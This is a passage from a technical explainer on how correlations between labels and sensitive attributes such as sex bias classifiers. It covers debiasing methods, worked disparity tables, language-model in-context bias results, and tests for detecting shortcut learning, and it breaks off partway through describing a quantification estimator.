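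The method first trains an encoder on the second dataset. The encoder turns each input into a list of numbers in two parts, one for information about the attribute and one for everything else. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the attribute from the part meant to exclude it, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. To keep the encoder from discarding useful information, the researchers used either an invertible network, which loses no information, or an autoencoder, which has to reconstruct the input from its encoding and the attribute.

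The developer then encodes the biased training set, discards the part of each encoding that represents the attribute, and trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. To check the result, the developer can set that part to zero and convert the encoding back into an image, which shows the same person with gender removed as far as possible. The method is named after this step.

In the experiment on smiling, the results were:

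| Method | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 61% | 0.63 |
| Removing gender using only the biased training set | 52% | 0.00 |
| Null-sampling, invertible network | 83% | 0.10 |
| Null-sampling, autoencoder | 82% | 0.05 |

The second row shows why the method needs another dataset. In the biased training set, everything that reveals a smile also predicts gender, so removing information about gender also removes information about the smile. The resulting classifier has learned almost nothing, and therefore treats men and women equally.

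The invertible network's accuracy depended on how many numbers the researchers set aside for gender. With 5 or 10 of roughly 12,000, accuracy was 84%. With 3, it was 60%, no better than without the method, and with 50 it was 68%. In the reconstructed photographs, the network often changed make-up, hair length and skin tone along with gender. Whether that is desirable depends on the task. For example, a bank that removed everything correlated with sex might also remove income.

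Adversarial support-matching, which Kehrenberg and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs recorded attributes in the labelled training data but not in the second dataset. It is best suited to cases where only one combination of label and attribute is missing from the training data. Suppose the training file has no creditworthy women but the unlabelled deployment file does. An adversary receives small sets of encoded applicants and is trained to predict which file each set came from. As long as the encoding reveals sex, the adversary can use the presence of creditworthy women to identify the deployment file. The encoder can prevent this by giving creditworthy women the same encodings as creditworthy men.

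The method works only if the sets are balanced. Deployment sets should contain all four combinations of label and attribute equally often, and training sets should use extra creditworthy men in place of the missing creditworthy women. The deployment data has no labels, so the researchers sort it into clusters and draw equally from each, which requires knowing the number of combinations. They prove that perfectly matched encodings contain no information about the attribute among people in the class with the missing combination.

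On the coloured digits, worst-group accuracy stayed at about 95% or higher when the researchers balanced the sets by clustering. On CelebA, where they removed each combination of smiling and gender in turn, at least one version of the method matched or beat the baselines that used no hidden labels. But clustering often made the CelebA results worse, because it correctly identified the missing combination only about 60% of the time.

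The method can't by itself separate two binary variables that are completely correlated in the training data. An encoder that keeps only creditworthiness makes balanced sets from the two files look alike, with half the people in each category, and so does an encoder that keeps only sex. Both also predict every training label. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity when one whole group is missing. The encoder may then learn an "unnatural" mixture of digit and colour, and their results varied much more from run to run in this case.

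### Newer methods and stated descriptions

Later work on disagreement has tried to relax DivDis's assumptions about the deployment data. If 75% of the bank's unlabelled applicants are aligned, creditworthiness and sex are still correlated among them. Two heads that had learned the two rules perfectly would have a mutual information of 0.13, and training would push them away from those rules to reduce it. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), developed at the same time as DivDis, trains models that disagree as much as possible on the unlabelled data. This suits deployment data in which every example is conflicting.

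Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called ACE in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The developer only has to set a minimum mix rate, which is the share of deployment examples on which the concepts disagree. With 1,000 unlabelled applicants and a minimum of 10%, ACE would select the 50 whom the first head is most likely to accept and the second to reject, and the 50 for whom the reverse is most likely. It would then train the heads to disagree more confidently about those 100, but not about the other 900.

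Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six completely correlated image and text datasets, with mix rates from 0.1 to 1. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and *Agree to Disagree* at 1, as the theory predicts. ACE with a minimum of 0.1 beat the other methods when the true rate was 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With a minimum of 0.5, it did well at rates of 0.5 and above but poorly at lower rates. A bank would therefore need a reasonable guess at how many of its applicants are conflicting, although the researchers propose a way to estimate this without labels.

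*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate unlabelled dataset, which makes the approach easier to use. But a training set with no conflicting examples gives the models no direct evidence of where the label and the attribute will differ.

With a pretrained language model, a developer can also state the intended concept in words. In the feature-strength study, researchers added an instruction to the training prompt, such as to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and ignore everything else. When they fine-tuned the whole model, naming a property moved the classifier towards it in the large majority of 1,326 cases, including most of those where the classifier had favoured the other property without the instruction. The labels were as ambiguous as before, so the missing information came from the instruction.

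The instruction had almost no effect on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. Even when the passage came after the instruction, the model's representation of the passage barely changed. Some of the strongest properties became weaker when the instruction named them, and naming lying, one of the weakest, had an effect only in a much larger model. A bank that fine-tuned a language model on loan applications could try telling it to judge repayment history and ignore sex, but the bank would still need applications from some creditworthy women to test whether the instruction had worked.

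## How far do the groups' acceptance rates move?

At an agreement rate of p = 0.9, the best classifier in the normal-distribution model accepts men with a repayment score above −1.10 and women with a score above +1.10. How many people clear each cut-off depends on the distribution of scores, which average +1 for creditworthy applicants and −1 for the others, both with a variance of 1. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and let c = ½ log(p/(1 − p)) be the distance of each cut-off from 0.

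| | Share accepted | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy men | Φ(1 + c) | 98% |
| Uncreditworthy men | Φ(−1 + c) | 54% |
| Creditworthy women | Φ(1 − c) | 46% |
| Uncreditworthy women | Φ(−1 − c) | 2% |

The classifier is more likely to approve a loan for an uncreditworthy man than for a creditworthy woman. If half of each group is creditworthy in the deployment population, it accepts 76% of men and 24% of women. A classifier with a cut-off of 0 for both groups would accept 50% of each.

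The same calculation for other agreement rates gives:

| Agreement rate in training | Men accepted | Women accepted | Demographic disparity | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 76% | −0.52 | 46% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 45% | 0.10 | 89% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 92% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 33% | 0.33 | 95% | 62% |
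| 0.9 | 76% | 24% | 0.52 | 98% | 46% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | over 99.9% | 10% |

The disparity grows faster as the correlation strengthens. Raising the agreement rate from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.10 to the disparity, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.38. Below 0.5, the groups' cut-offs swap and the classifier favours women.

Even a weak correlation can matter legally or politically. One common test is the 80% rule, which says that the lower of two groups' acceptance rates should be at least 80% of the higher. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to a collection of 100,000 face images. The bank's classifier would pass at an agreement rate of 0.6, where the ratio is 0.82, but fail at 0.7, where it is 0.66.

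In this model, the gap in acceptance rates between men and women is the same among creditworthy applicants as among uncreditworthy ones, so the disparity is 0.52 at p = 0.9 whatever share of applicants is creditworthy, as long as that share is equal in both groups. But the share does affect how far each group's rate moves. If only 20% of each group were creditworthy, the single cut-off would accept 30% of everyone. The biased classifier would accept 63% of men, a rise of 33 percentage points, and 11% of women, a fall of 19.

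On data like the training set, where 90% of men and 10% of women are creditworthy, the biased classifier accepts 94% of men and 6% of women. The disparity is 0.88, compared with 0.80 in the labels. The single cut-off, which ignores sex, has a disparity of 0.55 on the same data.

### Why the same correlation can do more or less damage

The figures so far are for a repayment score that alone classifies 84% of applicants correctly. With better evidence of creditworthiness, the best classifier relies less on sex. The next table gives the disparity for three repayment scores of different quality, in a population where sex and creditworthiness are independent.

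| Accuracy of the score alone | Disparity at p = 0.7 | Disparity at p = 0.9 | Disparity at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 84% | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

With an agreement rate of 0.9 between the label and sex, a bank's classifier could sort applicants mostly by sex if the bank's financial data is poor, but the same correlation would hardly affect the classifier if the data is excellent.

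The disparity also falls if the inputs reveal sex less clearly. Suppose the other features indicate the applicant's sex correctly with probability q, the agreement rate is 0.9 and the score is again 84% accurate. The disparity is then 0.52 at q = 1, 0.39 at q = 0.95, 0.15 at q = 0.8 and 0.02 at q = 0.6. It falls quickly because weaker clues move the cut-offs less and more often move them the wrong way for the applicant's actual sex.

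### Sampling the records or flipping the labels

Fabris and colleagues varied Pr(Y = S) from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 in the training data of Adult, COMPAS and the credit card dataset, and left the test data unaltered. They trained logistic regression classifiers on 500 examples each, with extra weight on the rarer label. They repeated each setting 300 times, using 5 random splits of the data, 6 ways of assigning the parts to training and testing, and 10 samples.

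They set the agreement rate p in two ways. The sampling protocol imitates selective data collection. They drew a share p of the examples at random from those with Y = S and the rest from those with Y ≠ S, so every label stayed correct. The flipping protocol imitates biased judgements. They drew 500 examples at random, then changed labels until a share p of group 1 had the positive label and a share p of group 0 had the negative one.

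The same p can produce different correlations under flipping and sampling. Flipping gives a gap of 2p − 1 between the groups' label rates, so the gap is zero at p = 0.5. Sampling keeps the uneven margins of the original data, so on Adult, sex and income are still correlated at p = 0.5, as they are in the full dataset. According to Ceccon and colleagues' figures, the correlation disappears at a p of about 0.34, so a classifier trained at 0.4 would still tend to favour men.

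The protocols also differ at the other extreme, p = 1. Sampling produces a training set of about 214 high-earning men and 286 low-earning women. Education and occupation still help to tell these groups apart, so the classifier can learn a mixture of income and sex. Flipping gives every man the positive label and every woman the negative one, whatever they earn. Education then helps only to the extent that it differs between men and women in general, because the classifier is trained to predict sex alone. Even at p = 0.9, flipping would introduce errors into about 200 of the 500 labels on Adult, nearly all by changing men's labels from low to high.

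These experiments are well suited to measuring how far acceptance rates move, but Fabris and colleagues mainly used them to test estimates of disparity. They state both the confusion of S with Y and the uneven effect on acceptance rates only as expectations, and their figures mainly plot the error of the estimates. The plot for the sampling protocol shows this error against Pr(Y = S), not the disparity itself. The plot for the flipping protocol has the classifier's true disparity on its horizontal axis, in steps of 0.1, so the disparity did vary widely, but the plot doesn't show which agreement rate produced each value.

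### Measurements in trained networks

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*. They trained about 3,000 models, many on images of handwritten digits with red or blue backgrounds. The label was whether the digit was even, and the background colour stood in for the sensitive attribute. The label and colour agreed in 50%, 90% or 99% of the 50,000 training images, but were always independent in the test set.

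The table shows the disparities for a simple fully connected network and a convolutional network (a type designed for images), both without any fairness method. The last column shows the disparity that the best classifier in the normal-distribution model would have if the intended evidence alone were 96% accurate. The convolutional network had that accuracy without a correlation.

| Agreement rate | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Best classifier in the model |
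|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

The disparity rose steeply with the correlation, as the model predicts, but the networks relied on colour more than the best classifier would. This excess reliance was largest at 0.99, even though the training set contained 500 conflicting images, which fits the evidence that training favours easy features. The comparison is rough because the evidence in an image of a digit may not follow a normal distribution.

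Accuracy fell from about 95% to 56% for both networks. The true figures may be somewhat worse, because Reddy and colleagues used the test set to pick the best result across their settings, separately for each metric.

In another experiment, Reddy and colleagues left the background colour uncorrelated with the label and instead correlated the label with the position of a small grey box, at an agreement rate of 0.9. Accuracy fell to 86% for the fully connected network and 90% for the convolutional one, so both networks used the box. But the disparity between red and blue backgrounds stayed at 0.04 or less. A bank that measures the disparity between men and women could miss a classifier that relies on age.

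Reddy and colleagues observed the same trend on Adult, with age as the sensitive attribute, but this evidence is weaker. They changed the correlation by changing how they divided people into two age groups. An ordinary network doesn't use the group variable, so its training data were the same each time. The disparity was 0.03 when the groups were people aged 25 to 43 and everyone else, and 0.22 when they were people under 30 and everyone else. Only 6% of high earners were under 30, compared with 36% of low earners. These results show that the network treated younger people differently, but not how its behaviour would change with a different training set.

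Other researchers report accuracy instead of acceptance rates. When all four combinations of label and attribute are equally common, demographic disparity equals accuracy on aligned examples minus accuracy on conflicting ones. In the bank's case, 98% minus 46% gives the same 0.52 as before. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of gap for photographs of six types of object, each of which usually appeared in one setting, such as grass or water. The gap widened as the strength of this link rose from 75% to 90% and then 95%. This extends the pattern to more realistic images and more than two labels, but not to people.

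### Language models that learn from examples

A language model can classify people without further training if its prompt contains worked examples. Group and outcome can be correlated in these examples too. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. It turned records from Adult into sentences and put 32 of them in the prompt with their labels. The gap between men's and women's rates of high income in these examples was 0, 0.5 or 1. The models then had to predict the income class of 200 other people, among whom men and women were equally likely to have a high income.

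| Gap in label rates among the examples | Disparity, GPT-3.5 | Disparity, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Both models favoured one sex before they were given any examples, so they must have learned a link between sex and income earlier. Balanced examples weakened that link. Examples in which sex and income were completely correlated raised GPT-4's disparity to 0.28, still far below the 1 of a classifier that predicts sex. It probably stayed well below 1 because the models had already learned how education and occupation relate to income, and didn't have to learn the task from 32 people. The models were also given each person's sex, unlike the bank's classifier.

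These numbers are imprecise. If half of the 200 people were women, the standard error of each disparity could be as large as 0.07, so the difference in disparity between the example sets with gaps of 0 and 0.5 could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's accuracy also rose, from 72% with balanced examples to 79% with completely correlated ones. Greater reliance on sex should have lowered accuracy on this test set, so the sets of examples may have differed in other ways.

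Later work has not produced a clear curve. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tested three small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on Adult with race as the sensitive attribute. The researchers gave each model 4 or 8 examples, chosen either at random or equally from each combination of race and income. The disparities were 0.01 to 0.07 with random examples and 0.01 to 0.08 with balanced ones. But accuracy was only 49% to 66% on a test set where guessing would give 50%, and a small disparity is not evidence of fairness if the classifier can't do the task. Without examples, two of the models had an accuracy of exactly 50% and a disparity of 0, as a model would get by giving everyone the same answer.

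Changing the mix of examples isn't always the same as changing the correlation. In one condition of *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), every example in the prompt comes from the disadvantaged group and has the favourable label. Because neither group nor label varies, their correlation is undefined. Another of the paper's methods flips the labels of selected examples to weaken the link between group and outcome, which is closer to the flipping protocol of Fabris and colleagues.

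Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, resembles ordinary training more closely. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers add controlled amounts of gender bias to preferences about hiring decisions. They train reward models, which score a language model's answers, on these preferences. They then fine-tune language models on the highest-scoring answers and test them on new hiring cases. A correlation in the preferences passes through two stages of learning, so the disparity in the final recommendations may be larger or smaller than the bias the researchers added.

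### What changes when the population changes

So far, the training data has varied and the deployment population has stayed the same. The reverse happens when a bank trains one classifier and uses it for years while its applicants change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study this case in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They assume that the share of people with the positive label, called the prevalence, can change by a different amount in each group, but that the features keep the same distribution within each combination of group and label. For example, a larger share of women may be creditworthy than before, but creditworthy women still have the same kinds of financial records.

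Under this assumption, a fixed classifier keeps the same true and false positive rates in each group. The reason is simple: these rates depend only on how the classifier treats people with a given label in a given group, and those people look the same as before. A classifier that satisfies equalised odds, which means that both rates are equal across groups, will therefore continue to satisfy it. Acceptance rates have no such protection. If π is the prevalence in a group, then

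acceptance rate = π · true positive rate + (1 − π) · false positive rate

and the acceptance rate moves with π whenever the classifier is better than guessing.

As found earlier, a correlation in the training data gives men and women very different true positive rates, because the prevalences in that data affect which classifier the bank gets. Once the bank has that classifier, later changes in prevalence don't affect its error rates, whether or not those rates are equal for men and women. The table compares the two classifiers from the start of this section on the two populations.

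| | Biased cut-offs, data like the training set | Biased cut-offs, independent population | Single cut-off, data like the training set | Single cut-off, independent population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate disparity | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Demographic disparity | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0 |

Each classifier has the same gap in true positive rates in both populations. A change in prevalence doesn't alter whether a classifier satisfies equalised odds, but this guarantee no longer applies if the bank retrains the classifier on the new population, because the cut-offs move.

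Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful classifier generally can't have equal acceptance rates both before and after such a change, unless the changes in the groups' prevalences happen to offset each other. Suppose the bank sets separate cut-offs so that it accepts half of the men and half of the women in its old file. Because 90% of the men in that file are creditworthy and only 10% of the women are, it needs a strict cut-off of about +0.87 for men and a lenient one of about −0.87 for women. If the bank applies the same cut-offs to a population where the sexes are equally creditworthy, it accepts 29% of men and 71% of women, so the disparity (men's rate minus women's) goes from zero to −0.42.

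The assumption of stable features holds if the bank lost records at random within each combination of sex and creditworthiness, and it holds in the sampling protocol of Fabris and colleagues. It is less plausible when the setting also changes. Lin and colleagues found that the correlations between sensitive attributes and labels differ substantially across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of faces. A smiling woman looks different in a cartoon than in a photograph, so a classifier's error rates could change along with the correlation.

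False labels also violate the assumption, but less noticeably. In the earlier example, bank officers mislabelled 100 uncreditworthy men and 100 creditworthy women. If they chose these people at random, the single cut-off accepts 84% of creditworthy applicants of either sex. But 100 of the 225 men recorded as creditworthy are not, and the classifier rightly rejects most of them. Measured against the recorded labels, its true positive rate is therefore 54% for men and 84% for women. A bank that trusted its records would conclude that the classifier was unfair to men, and might move the cut-offs in the wrong direction.

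## How can one tell whether a trained classifier has confused the two?

High accuracy on records like the training set is weak evidence that a classifier has not confused the two, because those records contain few of the people the confusion affects. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, where hair colour was correlated with gender. The networks were 95.3% accurate overall but only 43.4% accurate on the worst combination of hair colour and gender. The test set contained 180 blond men and 9,767 women who were not blond, so a network could misclassify every blond man and lose less than two percentage points of accuracy.

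Unequal acceptance rates don't prove that the classifier has confused the label with the group, though they are easier to notice. On records like the bank's, a classifier that never makes a mistake accepts 90% of men and 10% of women. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound showing that if a classifier accepts two groups at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence between them. That difference is 0.8 in the bank's file, so such a classifier would misjudge at least 40% of one sex.

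### The four-cell test

The basic test is to calculate the acceptance rate for each of the four combinations of label and attribute in a group of people where the two are uncorrelated. The table shows the rates the bank would see with four classifiers.

| | Ignores sex | Absorption | Conflation | Weaker evidence about women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy men accepted | 84% | 98% | 100% | 84% |
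| Uncreditworthy men accepted | 16% | 54% | 100% | 16% |
| Creditworthy women accepted | 84% | 46% | 0% | 69% |
| Uncreditworthy women accepted | 16% | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 72% | 50% | 77% |
| Demographic disparity | 0 | 0.52 | 1 | 0 |

The first classifier uses the single cut-off at 0, the second uses the separate cut-offs for an agreement rate of 0.9, and the third is the group rule. Under absorption, being creditworthy raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 44 percentage points and being a man raises it by 52, whereas under conflation creditworthiness has no effect on the chance of acceptance.

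The last column shows a different fault. The repayment score averages only +0.5 for creditworthy women and −0.5 for other women, so it separates them less well than it separates the men. The classifier makes more mistakes about women, but in both directions, and it accepts men and women equally often. Under absorption, women's acceptance rates are lower whether or not they are creditworthy. Both faults reduce worst-group accuracy, so the bank needs the acceptance rates to tell them apart.

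The four rates don't depend on how many people are in each cell. The bank can therefore calculate them from an unbalanced test set, as long as the people in each cell are representative, and then weight the cells equally to get the last two rows. But estimates from small cells are imprecise. An acceptance rate of 46% has a standard error of 10 percentage points when it is based on 25 creditworthy women, compared with 2.5 points when it is based on 400.

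A table like this can't show why the groups differ. Suppose the bank uses a single cut-off, but every man's score is 1.10 higher than in the original model and every woman's is 1.10 lower, perhaps because employers pay women less. The results would be identical to the absorption column, even though the classifier doesn't use sex. To separate the explanations, one can train a second classifier on balanced data and compare the two, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* does for photographs. One can also examine what the classifier represents internally and test whether that affects its decisions.

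### Encoding is not the same as use

Researchers usually test whether a network encodes a sensitive attribute by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the frozen network's internal features. A successful probe shows that the features contain information about the attribute, but the network's decisions may not depend on it.

Parikh and colleagues point out that features relevant only to the label can still reveal the group when the label's prevalence differs between groups. Suppose the bank's network calculated only the repayment score. In the bank's file, a probe that guessed "man" for every score above 0 would be right 77% of the time, because most of the men are creditworthy and most of the women are not. In a population where sex and creditworthiness were unrelated, the probe would be right 50% of the time. Probing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants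 separately would remove this effect.

The network's final layer might still ignore the features that reveal the group. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote that it is unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a network's features encode a patient characteristic and whether a classifier uses it. They trained linear classifiers to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia, from the internal features that six pretrained networks produced for 230,697 chest X-rays. They then subtracted the part of the features that a linear model could predict from a given characteristic, retrained the classifiers, and recorded how far the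 AUC fell.

| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Average fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these attributes to read from the features, but removing it made almost no difference. Across 24 attributes, the strength of the association between attribute and finding explained about half the variation in the falls. This fits the earlier model of absorption, in which an attribute barely correlated with the label has little effect, even when the inputs reveal it clearly.

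The study removed only linear information, and a small nonlinear network could still recover sex from the altered features with an AUC of 0.97, and race with an AUC of 0.91. The drops in performance also measure how much an attribute helped on patients from the same hospital, so they could understate the harm to the few patients who don't fit a correlation.

Kim and colleagues also measured differences in performance between groups. The AUC gap between racial groups averaged 0.069, about 46 times the drop in AUC from removing race. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the AUC by 0.026 but did not narrow the gaps between sexes or between age groups. A performance gap between groups is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses the sensitive attribute.

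### The shortcut test

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) describe a four-step method called ShorT in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They vary how strongly a network encodes an attribute and check whether its fairness changes too.

1. Add a second output layer, or head, that predicts the attribute from the same internal features as the diagnosis.
2. Train many copies of the network with different weights on the second head's updates. A positive weight strengthens the encoding of the attribute. A negative weight reverses the updates and weakens it.
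3. Freeze each copy, train a probe on it to measure the encoding, and measure the copy's fairness.
4. Calculate the correlation between encoding and unfairness across the copies.

A significant correlation indicates shortcut learning, which Brown and colleagues define as an effect of the attribute that makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. Under this definition, a model that uses an attribute such as age is not necessarily taking a shortcut, because age can be a legitimate reason to expect a disease.

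They first applied the test to age and effusion (fluid around the lungs) in a public collection of chest X-rays. They trained 125 networks, using 25 weights and five random seeds for each weight, and measured unfairness by how steeply the true and false positive rates changed with the patient's age. They then repeated the experiment on two subsets of the data, one with a stronger correlation between age and effusion and one with almost none. They also tested acne predictions from a network that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs.

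| Condition and data | Difference in mean age between patients with and without it | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased subset | 11.2 years | 0.67 | under 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced subset | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results are good evidence that the test works, because the researchers controlled the correlation and the test gave the expected results. The average AUC was 0.901 on the biased subset and 0.882 on the original data, so a developer who looked only at performance would have preferred the biased version.

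The experiment also shows that a probe alone reveals little about whether a classifier has confused the two. Brown and colleagues compared networks from which probes could predict age equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The disparity in performance over a decade of age averaged 47% for networks trained on the biased subset and 1.6% for those trained on the balanced one.

In a separate test on race and enlarged hearts, encoding and unfairness had a correlation of 0.47. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the original's reliance on race had not made it more accurate than they were.

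Acne is an exception. The condition was strongly correlated with age, and the network encoded age and detected acne much less reliably in older patients, but the test found no significant link between encoding and unfairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne looking different at different ages or labels of unequal quality. They may be right, but the test's correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data, so a shortcut cannot safely be ruled out.

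ShorT has other limits. It indicates whether a shortcut is present but not how much damage it does. The weights have to produce a wide range of encoding strengths, and each group needs enough patients for a reliable measure of fairness. The developer also needs to know the attribute and be able to retrain the network many times, so a bank that had bought a finished classifier from a supplier could not run the test itself.

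### Does stronger encoding go with larger gaps?

Yang and colleagues seem to disagree with Brown and colleagues about the value of probes. As noted earlier, Yang and colleagues found that chest X-ray models with more demographic information tended to be less fair. They trained 3,456 models on one X-ray collection, covering four diagnostic tasks, four attributes and six training methods. They measured the gap between groups in the rate of errors that would delay treatment, either a missed disease or a false all-clear. Gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

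The correlation between encoding and these gaps ranged from 0.59 for sex in models that detected a collapsed lung to 0.82 for age in models that predicted whether an X-ray was normal.

The two studies are compatible. Yang and colleagues compared models trained for the same task on the same data, where the correlation between label and attribute was fixed. Under the same conditions, Brown and colleagues found a strong link between encoding and fairness in their biased subset, but no significant link in their balanced subset or for acne. A probe can therefore help a developer choose between versions of a model that has a shortcut, but no level of encoding is safe or dangerous in general. Yang and colleagues varied the training settings and did not change the encoding directly, so some other difference between the models could have affected both encoding and fairness.

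Their results on X-rays from other sources are more worrying for anyone who tests a classifier only once. For 16 combinations of task and attribute, they compared the models' fairness on the original data with their fairness on the new data. In one combination, the correlation between the two was 0.98, so the fairest models remained the fairest. In five others, the correlation was negative. One model that detected normal X-rays had almost equal false positive rates for men and women where it was trained. At another hospital, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so the model wrongly classified more sick women as normal.

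Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to a smaller gap on average than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original data. Probes can therefore help choose a model, but a bank would still need to run the four-cell test on its own applicants.

### Searching for a shortcut without attribute labels

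All of these tests require the developer to know which attribute to look for and to have it recorded. Vitry and colleagues propose a method for images that needs only the correct labels and a set of held-back examples.

One method first breaks down a network's internal features into about ten recurring patterns, called concepts, and identifies each by the image patches that activate it most. For each image the network misclassifies, the method then calculates how the internal features would have to change to correct the mistake, while the network's weights stay the same. It uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change reduces the error fastest.

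Suppose a network recognises water birds partly by the water behind them. It may miss a water bird on land, and adding the water concept would correct this mistake. It may also mistake a land bird on water for a water bird, and removing the concept would correct that error. If adding a concept regularly corrects missed examples and removing it regularly corrects false alarms, the concept is likely a shortcut. The bird's shape should show this pattern much less, because a missed water bird already has the right shape.

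On Waterbirds, the method identified about four suspicious concepts per network, and their patches mostly showed backgrounds such as vegetation or sea. The researchers then suppressed these concepts to check that the network used them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, whereas it was 43.7% when they suppressed the same number of random concepts.

The results on CelebA were less clear. The concepts identified there had an average correlation with gender of only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the other concepts, and their patches seemed to show the shape and length of hair. Suppressing these concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random suppression gave 45.4% on average but varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak. Vitry and colleagues think that gender is spread too widely across a face for small patches to capture it as a single concept.

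The method also relies on the network making mistakes on the held-back images. If the label and the attribute coincide completely in those images, a network that predicts the attribute makes no mistakes, so the method cannot detect the confusion. Someone still has to look at the patches and recognise that, for example, long hair is a proxy for gender.

### Combining several detectors

*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines existing tests in one software package. It includes more than 20 methods, such as probes, clustering and fairness measures, and counts how many flag a given attribute. The main tests need attribute labels but can run on a network's output features without access to the network itself.

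The researchers tested 12 of the methods on artificial data in which they controlled the strength of the shortcut. Three methods flagged a shortcut every time, even when there was none. One of the three was demographic parity, which compares the groups' acceptance rates. Requiring at least seven of the 12 methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but would also have missed the weakest shortcut, which only five methods flagged.

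Six to eight of 13 methods flagged sex in one collection of chest X-rays, and five or six did in another. Without the three unreliable methods, three to five of the remaining ten flagged sex in the first collection, and two or three did in the second. In CelebA, seven of those ten methods flagged each of three labels, such as blond hair, that are known to be correlated with gender.

The probes in this package detected sex in the X-rays but missed race, which other methods flagged. Cajas and colleagues suggest that networks encode race less linearly. But Kim and colleagues' linear probes recovered race from one of the same collections with an average AUC of 0.83. Their comparison of Black and White patients used about 182,000 images, whereas Cajas and colleagues had about 1,500 images from that collection and grouped all non-White patients together. A negative result from a probe may therefore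 reflect the sample, the grouping or the threshold. Cajas and colleagues also caution that detecting an attribute does not show that a model relies on it.

### Auditing when the attribute is not recorded

The bank doesn't know its applicants' sex, so it can't divide them into the four cells. It could predict each person's sex from the application, but *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that this often introduces bias and legal concerns. Fabris and colleagues recommend quantification instead, which estimates what share of a set of people belongs to a group without having to classify each person correctly.

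Group shares are enough to calculate acceptance rates:

acceptance rate of men = share of men among those accepted × overall acceptance rate / share of men among all applicants

Suppose the classifier accepts half of all applicants, and the bank estimates that men make up 76% of those accepted and 24% of those rejected. Men are then half of all applicants, and their acceptance rate is 0.76 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 76%. The rate for women is 24%, so the disparity is 0.52.

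To estimate the shares, the bank needs an auxiliary dataset with the same features as the applications and a record of each person's sex. The training data and the new applications cannot replace it, because neither shows which features go with which sex. The bank runs its loan classifier on the auxiliary data, then trains one estimator of the share of men on the people the classifier accepts and another on those it rejects.

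The simplest estimator, classify-and-count, predicts everyone's sex and counts the predictions. Suppose that men make up 76% of the accepted people in the auxiliary data, but only 50% of the people the bank now accepts. Each application contains one clue to sex, which is right 70% of the time. If the clue indicates a man, the estimated probability that the applicant is a man is 0.88. If it indicates a woman, the probability is still 0.58, because most accepted people in the auxiliary data were men. Classify-and-count therefore counts everyone as a man and estimates the share of men at 100%.

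SLD, named after the three researchers who proposed it, keeps the probabilities and corrects them:

1. Average the probabilities to get a new estimate of the share of men.
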